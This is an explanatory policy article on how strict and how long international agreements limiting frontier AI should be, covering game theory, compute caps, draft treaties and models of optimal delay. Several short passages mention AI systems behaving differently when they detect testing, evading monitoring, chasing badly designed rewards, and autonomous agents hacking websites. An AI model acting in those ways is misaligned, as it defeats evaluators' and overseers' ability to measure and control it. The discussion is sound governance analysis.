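# How Long and How Strict International Agreements on Frontier AI Should Be

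## The decisions a treaty designer faces

In an international agreement on frontier AI, states promise to restrain work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including efforts to build stronger ones. Governments have signed declarations about AI safety, and the United States and China began talks on AI incidents in 2026, but no agreement in force limits how powerful a system a country may build. Anyone drafting such an agreement has to choose how strict its limits should be and how long they should last. These choices are hard to separate because a government may accept a limit for one year that it would refuse for ten.

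### What an agreement would restrain, and why

Training a frontier system takes many thousands of advanced chips, so compute is an obvious thing to limit. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, often measured in total operations. States could also limit what finished systems can do, who may use them, or the research that laboratories may carry out.

The most sweeping version is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from a team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team favours a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophe. It thinks reaching that confidence might take decades of research. It also wants states to build the monitoring, legal powers and institutions for a Halt in advance,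 whether or not they use them.

The case for acting internationally rests on harms that cross borders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how, if a similar intrusion happened between the United States and China, either government could convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

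The MIRI team has much larger harms in mind: loss of human control over AI, misuse by terrorists or careless actors, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian regime. The intrusions have already happened, whereas the claim that near-term superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would by default end in human extinction is a contested forecast. Concern about AI's dangers also extends into the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

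Competition makes these dangers worse if it leads developers to take less care. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already pushes companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as systems become more capable. Sarah Kreps disagrees about the source of the danger. She expects miscalculation to come mainly from a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, and therefore thinks a faster, more open race might be more stable. Treaty limits that slow the work without letting states see each other's progress could prolong that period.

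### Length and ambition

An agreement's length is how long its limits bind states before the limits expire or the parties renew or renegotiate them. Its ambition, which political scientists also call depth, is how far it moves states from what they would do without it.

In an invented case, two states lead in AI, and without an agreement the largest training run in each grows fourfold every year. Their diplomats are considering two draft agreements. One forbids any growth for a year and then expires; the other permits threefold growth a year for ten years. The table shows the largest run as a multiple of its size on the day of signature, assuming that each state grows its largest run as fast as the agreement allows and returns to fourfold growth when the agreement expires.

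| End of year | No agreement | One-year freeze | Ten years of threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 59,049 |

The freeze immediately puts developers one year behind their old path and adds no further delay. The milder treaty takes nearly five years to cause the same delay, but by the end of its term the delay has grown to about two years.

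The two agreements offer governments different trade-offs. Under the freeze, each government gives up three-quarters of next year's training run, perhaps leaving data centres idle, but has to judge only one year of technology and politics. Under the ten-year treaty, it gives up only a quarter of the run in the first year, but binds future governments to a formula for machines that nobody can yet describe. The freeze is also easy to undo, because developers who keep buying chips during the year and switch them all on when it ends may catch up to where they would have been without it.

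A treaty's ambition depends on what states would have done without it, so nobody can judge it from the text alone. In this example, a treaty that permits fourfold growth has no ambition, however strict its wording and however perfect the compliance. If a chip shortage slowed growth to threefold, the ten-year treaty would stop restraining anyone, even though its text had not changed.

### Why neither state slows down alone

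Economists call a situation a game when each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose each of the two states can either race or restrain itself for a year. Racing brings the racer a benefit of 4, in income and military strength, but creates risks that lower each state's result by 3. The harm to the other state is an externality, meaning harm to someone who had no part in the decision and receives no compensation. Each cell below gives A's result, then B's.

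| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| A races | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −3 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −2 when they could have had 0. This is the prisoners' dilemma, and the standard argument for a treaty is that each state would give up its freedom to race in return for the other doing the same.

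The argument holds only for some values of b, the benefit to a state that races, and c, the damage its racing does to each state. Two states face a prisoners' dilemma when b is larger than c but smaller than 2c. If c is larger than b, each state does best to stop racing, whatever the other does, and needs no treaty. If b is larger than 2c, both gain from the race and neither should want a treaty to stop it.

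Much of the disagreement over AI treaties is about these two quantities. A government that shared the MIRI team's estimate of the danger would put c above b. President Trump seems closer to the view that b exceeds 2c. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good".

Fear of falling behind can make two governments race even when both think racing is foolish. Suppose the damage rises to 5, and a state that holds back while its rival races loses a further 2. A state that expects the other to hold back now prefers to do the same (0 against −1), while one that expects a race prefers to join it (−6 against −7). Game theorists call this an assurance game. A treaty in this game would mostly have to give each side reliable evidence of what the other is doing, since neither has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to hold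 back. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two games real governments are in, and they may not agree about it themselves.

### What keeps a promise in force

Treaties are legally binding, but no world police force enforces them as a court can enforce a contract, and governments can often withdraw. Economists therefore ask whether an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because doing so serves its interests better than breaking it.

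The answer depends on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits and sacrifices the further off they are. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values a benefit next year at 90 percent of the same benefit today, and a benefit ten years away at about 35 percent. It will care little about a delay that comes late in a long treaty. It will also care little about sacrifices that fall on its successors, which makes long, mild restrictions easy to promise.

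When the two states play the prisoners' dilemma every year without end, each can threaten to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. A state that cheats then gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. With a discount factor δ, the later losses have a present value of 2δ/(1−δ), which at least equals the gain when δ is one-third or more. Most governments would meet that threshold. If the first-year gain were 10, δ would have to be at least 0.83. If a single year of cheating put a state so far ahead that the other could never catch up, the threat to race later would not deter it.

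Beliefs about how decisive an AI lead would be therefore matter a great deal. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a lead would be less decisive. He argues that even a state with an enormous AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because it could neither count on destroying the rival's weapons nor build a perfect defence against them. Karl Mueller adds, in the same volume, that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a false belief in a decisive lead could be enough to provoke an attack.

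A fixed end date can also weaken a treaty before it expires. In the last year of a ten-year treaty, neither state has any future cooperation left to lose, so both race. Knowing this, neither has a reason to hold back in the ninth year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Governments rarely calculate this strictly, and a fair chance of renewal gives them a reason to keep cooperating, but what they expect after the treaty expires still affects how they behave before then.

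Threats to retaliate also work only if states can detect cheating. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, again in the Kreps volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems often function identically, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe would rather see a cartel of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. Their objection applies most strongly to a ban on military uses. A cap on all large training runs would not require inspectors to separate military from civilian work, though they would still need access to data centres that governments regard as sensitive.

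No treaty can regulate everything that matters. Economists call an agreement an incomplete contract when it fixes some actions and leaves others to each party. A cap on compute, for instance, may leave states free to decide how much to spend on more efficient algorithms or on safety research. Those decisions affect the next negotiation. If a state invests in making restraint easier for itself, its partners may demand more of it. A state that foresees this may invest less to begin with, which is known as the hold-up problem. Economists' models of treaty length, first developed for climate agreements, are largely about this problem.

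### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

Existing international instruments on AI deal with principles, risk management and the exchange of information, and none puts a ceiling on frontier development. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they did not commit to any limits. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, but it does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use. The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a recurring global dialogue on AI. The European Union's AI Act, a regional law, places extra safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it lets them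 train larger models.

Talks between the United States and China matter most because these two countries lead the field. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed until Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held the first session in September.

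At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither president sought a slowdown. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and saying China did too, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two countries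 kept competing, and in the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres.

These steps are modest, since neither country has to build anything more slowly because of them. An incident channel could still help in an assurance game, where much of the problem is a lack of reliable information. The two sides would first need to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, which one investor quoted by The Straits Times called the real questions.

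A treaty that sets limits on AI seems a long way off. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

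The US and China had set the next session of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency there, hopes to agree an AI compact at the 2027 summit in Manchester, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites Politico.

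### The order of the decisions

Under these conditions, a treaty designer first has to decide what to limit, because a cap on compute and a ban on certain capabilities require different inspectors and leave different loopholes. The designer then has to decide how much delay to seek, which depends on whether the extra time is for safety research, better monitoring or preparation by governments. The length of the delay determines how strict the limits have to be. The designer can choose how long the treaty should last only after making these decisions, because the hypothetical one-year and five-year treaties above produced similar delays.

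Enforcement problems may force the designer to revise all of these decisions. If inspectors would need eight months to find a secret project that could succeed in six, the states have to change the limits or look for better ways to detect such projects. Membership raises a similar problem, because a country outside the agreement could continue the work that members had stopped if it had enough chips and skilled people. The designer must also decide how the limits will end, which comes last in the drafting but which states will have in mind from the day they sign. The limits could expire on a set date, continue until the parties agree on new ones, or loosen once the parties have met a stated safety condition.

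## Choosing what to limit and how tightly

A good limit restrains whatever makes AI dangerous, and rival governments can verify compliance without trusting each other. No single quantity meets both criteria well. A system's abilities are most closely tied to the danger, but developers often discover them only after building it. Chips are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether they are training a dangerous system or running a harmless one.

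### Five things a treaty could limit

Draft treaties often limit training compute because developers can estimate it before a run begins, so a government can forbid the run in advance. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, the MIRI team that proposed the Halt. They write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a system's capabilities before training it.

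Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap weakens over time. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses no training compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A cap of 10^26, ten times the level at which the EU's extra safety duties begin, would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier.

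A treaty could instead limit the total number of advanced chips. This is easier to check, since a few companies control the supply. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. They think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 top-end chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find. However, a chip limit would restrict hospitals and software companies that only want to run existing models, and would still let a state devote all its permitted chips to one dangerous project.

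Limits on measured capability follow the risk more closely. States could, for example, forbid any system able to automate AI research. But inspectors would have to test the system after training, when someone could already steal or misuse it. A system might also behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating them.

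Research bans address improvements in algorithms, which a compute cap does not limit. They are also the hardest limits to verify, because a new idea may leave no physical trace. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, few enough for inspectors to interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

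The last possibility is to regulate how developers work. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI writes a "safety case" before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Dario Amodei wants the law to go further, by letting public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release and by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Outsiders can check whether a company has filed a safety case far more easily than they can judge whether its argument is sound. A foreign government would also struggle to tell whether a company was using a model internally during the waiting period.

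Because of these weaknesses, the MIRI draft combines several limits. Its compute cap stops large training runs, its chip register makes secret runs harder, and its research ban slows the progress that would otherwise make small runs dangerous.

### From disclosure to a halt

Disclosure is the least ambitious option. States would report incidents, large data centres or planned training runs, but could build whatever they liked. Compulsory safety practices are the next step up, and delay a developer only if it fails a test or has to wait for approval. A growth limit, such as the hypothetical ten-year treaty that allowed threefold growth, slows everyone. A ceiling lets developers advance only to a fixed point. A halt stops frontier development at once, and its strictest version sets the cap below what developers have already built.

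Scher and colleagues suggest that states could move toward binding caps in stages. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations and limited information sharing. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would put binding caps into force only after testing inspection methods. Scher and colleagues present this as one possible path and do not recommend it over others.

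The ladder is only a rough guide, because the order can change with where each limit is set. A cap of 10^27 operations would have restrained almost none of the Claude models that McCandlish described, whereas a strict auditor with the power to block training might have delayed several. A cap of 10^24, by contrast, would be severe. If a developer's largest run had grown fourfold a year and now used 10^26 operations, the cap would cut it a hundredfold, undoing a little over three years of growth. The developer would keep its newer algorithms, so its model would still be better than one of the same size from three years earlier.

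### What the main proposals contain

The MIRI draft sets its main cap at 10^24 operations and bans any training run above it. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. An international technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the main cap.

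Some existing systems already exceeded the cap when the team wrote the draft. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The draft therefore also forbids developers from using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. This would prevent large modifications without requiring governments to recall every copy.

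Under a separate hardware rule, states would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspection. The team chose this limit to fit the compute thresholds. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but completing a banned run would be impractical. The team describes its thresholds as best guesses that need further study.

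The draft has no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, and the halt would continue until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Any state could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it moved towards superintelligence after leaving, the other states could still use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force to stop it.

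*AI 2040* offers a different route, called Plan A. It was written by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, as a detailed scenario of what governments should do, without predicting that they will. In the scenario, the United States and China lead an international agreement in 2029, limit AI to the level of top human experts from 2030, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, with superintelligence arriving that year instead of in 2030.

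Plan A is at first less ambitious than the MIRI draft because it lets AI improve until it reaches the ceiling. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that research on aligning and controlling AI also continues, and contrasts the plan with a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S. A ceiling based on human experts would be hard to define for systems with uneven abilities. Pachocki reports that an OpenAI model has already produced groundbreaking mathematics. Negotiators would have to decide whether a system breaks the limit when it surpasses experts in one field or only when it does so in most.

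A third plan, *A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, asks for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences for powerful models. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty in 2025. Above a compute threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would audit each developer's models, security and management, and could pause the work only if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty's strictness would therefore depend on the auditors' judgement, and could range from almost no restrictions to a near halt in development.

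Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is much closer to a disclosure agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these requires a cap on compute or capability, although independent checks could delay a developer if the final text let inspectors refuse approval.

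| Proposal | Main limit | Stated length | Parties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No training above 10^24 operations; approval above 10^22; research bans | Unlimited, with reviews every three years | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | 12 months' notice, with large chip clusters given up or disabled |
| Plan A | Top human expert level from 2030; pause from 2035 | From 2029 to the restart in 2040 | Led by the United States and China | Development restarts in 2040 |
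| *A Narrow Path* | No superintelligence; licences for powerful models | 20 years | All countries | Controlled development once safeguards exist |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a compute threshold; pause if risk is unacceptable | Pauses depend on the risk found | States, through their AI safety institutes | Work resumes once risk is acceptable |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure and independent checks | Still to be negotiated | Britain hopes for agreement through the G20 | Still to be negotiated |

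The lengths in the table measure different things. *A Narrow Path* calls for a delay of 20 years. The unlimited term in the MIRI draft is a legal rule and gives little indication of how long the halt would last. Plan A's 11 years include a period in which developers can still make progress.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

On the day of Burnham's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed that the limits rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The test for the first limit would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

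Altman and Brockman's proposal is for companies and gives governments no specific role. As Diario TI notes, it also leaves open where the first limit should be set, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It matters to treaty designers because it suggests a unit for measuring how capable AI has become.

That unit is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers take a passage that the model has not encountered in training and look at the probability it assigned to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, given the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is

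−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Developers also call its log-perplexity at the end of this phase its pretraining loss.

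Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. He writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Small differences in score came with large differences in ability, but he acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

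Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own pretraining losses and arguing that they would make a poor limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the OpenAI figures he used and scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

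| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among companies to keep loss at or above 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A treaty designer who judged progress by loss would have seen almost none between GPT-4o and o3, although the capability score rose by 22 points.

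Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure by making their models look worse than they are to stay within the limit. A company might, for example, leave out training text that resembles the test passages, so that its model scores badly on the test while improving elsewhere. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

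Kaplan would combine several measures: capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors based at AI companies, and a delay before those companies use a new model to develop its successor. Together, these measures would track the danger more closely than loss does, but they would be harder to put into a treaty because states would have to agree on several tests and on what to do when results conflicted.

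The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, and both he and Altman want to use it alongside other measurements. The case for including it has also grown stronger recently. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but have improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A limit based on loss would have missed most of the earlier progress but might catch more of the current progress.

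Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI measure it on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Microsoft reported a directly comparable score of 0.819 for one of its models because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. The United States and China would need a similar arrangement, with a test set that neither side could tailor its training to.

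### The case against binding limits

Some opponents of binding limits point to the benefits people would lose. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that stopping AI forever was neither possible nor desirable because AI could bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge. OpenAI's Sam Altman still distinguishes pacing AI development from stopping it. Semafor reports that supporters of faster development have criticised Plan A because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

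The drafters reply that their limits would leave many of the benefits in place. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models and allows for specialised systems. Plan A would preserve much more. Under its slowdown, economic growth would still roughly double every year and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo by Luisa Rodriguez. If the forecast is right, growth on that scale would answer the complaint about lost abundance, but it would hardly reassure anyone worried about social upheaval.

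The reply is weaker for the MIRI draft, which the MIRI team accepts would sacrifice useful capabilities. If states had adopted the draft when it appeared in November 2025, OpenAI would probably never have trained the model behind its mathematical results. The benefits lost by keeping AI at its 2025 level are therefore easier to see now. Giving them up could still be justified if the MIRI team is right about the danger, but someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has little reason to accept the loss.

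Another objection is that limits could concentrate power. Altman fears that one person or company will use AI to impose a worldview on everyone else, and he does not want any single country or laboratory to gain outsized power. He raises this in support of pacing, but it also applies to a treaty that gives a few governments control over chips and research. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian governments could abuse central chip facilities and the monitoring of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

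The draft treaty offers limited protection to smaller states. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, each with a veto. The council could amend the treaty by agreement among its members, while other countries could only make recommendations. Broader voting rights would reduce this imbalance but would slow down rule changes when the technology advanced.

Finally, a country that accepts limits may lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team replies that a coalition containing both countries and their close allies would control the supply of advanced chips. The coalition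 could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, offer computing power to countries that joined and, in extreme cases, disable a dangerous project.

Scher and colleagues concede that this would not remove the risk entirely, since researchers outside the coalition might eventually find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Their answer also does little to reassure an American official who sees China as the main rival, because the treaty would deliberately give up the American lead. They defend this by arguing that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous for both countries.

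## Choosing how much delay to seek

A treaty designer needs to know how long a delay would be worth having if every state complied before asking what states could enforce. Delay makes AI safer only if researchers and governments use the time well, and people go without the benefits of safe advanced AI in the meantime. The usual economic rule is to extend the delay until the reduction in risk from one more year is worth less than the benefits lost in that year.

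Let R(n) be the probability of catastrophe after a delay of n years, and let c be the loss from waiting another year, as a share of the value of a safe outcome. Another year of delay is worthwhile if R(n) − R(n+1) is greater than c. Under this rule, a delay can end while considerable danger remains, if waiting longer would hardly reduce it.

### A worked example

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan simulates a pause by two rival countries, one six months behind the other in AI. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The pause begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research. Without a pause, the leading country would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

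| Length of pause | Probability of catastrophe | Risk removed by the last 12 months | Worth it if a year costs 2%? | Worth it if a year costs 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | – | – |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 points | Yes | Yes |
| 24 months | 6.7% | 20 points | Yes | Yes |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 4.4 points | Yes | No |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.8 points | No | No |

If each year of delay reduces the value of a safe outcome by 2 percent, a third year is worthwhile but a fourth is not. At 5 percent, the third year isn't worthwhile either, so the two countries should resume after two years.

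In the model, the early years of delay remove the most risk. Danger comes both from using existing systems and from building stronger ones, and safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. A year of research at the normal pace cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, so each further year has less danger left to remove.

What developers do during the pause matters as much as its length. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 29 percent when it moves its research compute into safety, but 71 percent when it uses all its compute to serve customers. Better safety work can also replace extra time. If both countries pause for 24 months, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the risk from 6.7 to about 4 percent. A third year would then lower it by only about 2.5 percentage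 points.

Gan's inputs are assumptions for a scenario, and several come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. They include a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if a single leading programme runs at full speed. Changing one input can change the answer. If the last stretch of development takes 36 months instead of 18, the risk is still 26 percent after a two-year pause and 10 percent after three. The third year then cuts the risk by 16 percentage points, which easily justifies a loss of 5 percent.

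Gan also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. If the second country instead continues until it has built its own system, the probability of catastrophe is 79 percent after a 24-month pause and 99 percent without one. The pause still helps, but the designer would also have to deal with the second country's programme.

### What a year of delay costs

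The figures of 2 and 5 percent are only illustrations. One way to find a real figure is to count the people who would die during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

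Bostrom assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. By this measure, launching is worth the risk if x is below about 97 percent.

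Waiting for a safer launch is a third option. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ after it. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays in years:

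| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Very fast safety progress shortens the delay worth seeking because researchers soon finish most of the work. Very slow progress can also shorten it, since people die while the risk barely changes. The harm from a year of delay is roughly the loss of the 2.5 percent of people who die during it. By that measure, the third year of Gan's pause would be worthwhile, but the fourth would not.

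Someone concerned mainly with humanity's long-term survival would see much less harm in waiting. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), the harm is the background risk of some other existential catastrophe before superintelligence arrives. The best time to launch is when another year of safety progress would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as that year's background risk would lower it. Even the fourth year of Gan's pause would be worthwhile if the background risk were 0.1 percent a year, but not if it were 1 percent.

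### When delay adds to the danger

Delay can raise total risk if AI would protect people from other threats. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that postponing superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it when the risk from AI is comparatively low. The other threats he considers include synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

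*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes a broader case for speed. In its basic model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends on the level of technology, so spending less time at each dangerous level reduces total risk, provided technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Permanent stagnation also ends in catastrophe, because even a small yearly risk adds up without limit.

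Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add governments that can give up consumption for safety. Richer societies are willing to give up more, so risk may rise at first and later fall. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. In one simulation, civilisation currently faces a risk of about 0.1 percent a year and has a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

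This result applies when all technologies speed up together, whereas an AI pause would slow dangerous development while safety research continued. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as (1 + t)⁻². If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk stays finite and civilisation may survive. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, and safety does not speed up with it, catastrophe becomes certain. A pause that lets safety research catch up would instead reduce the risk.

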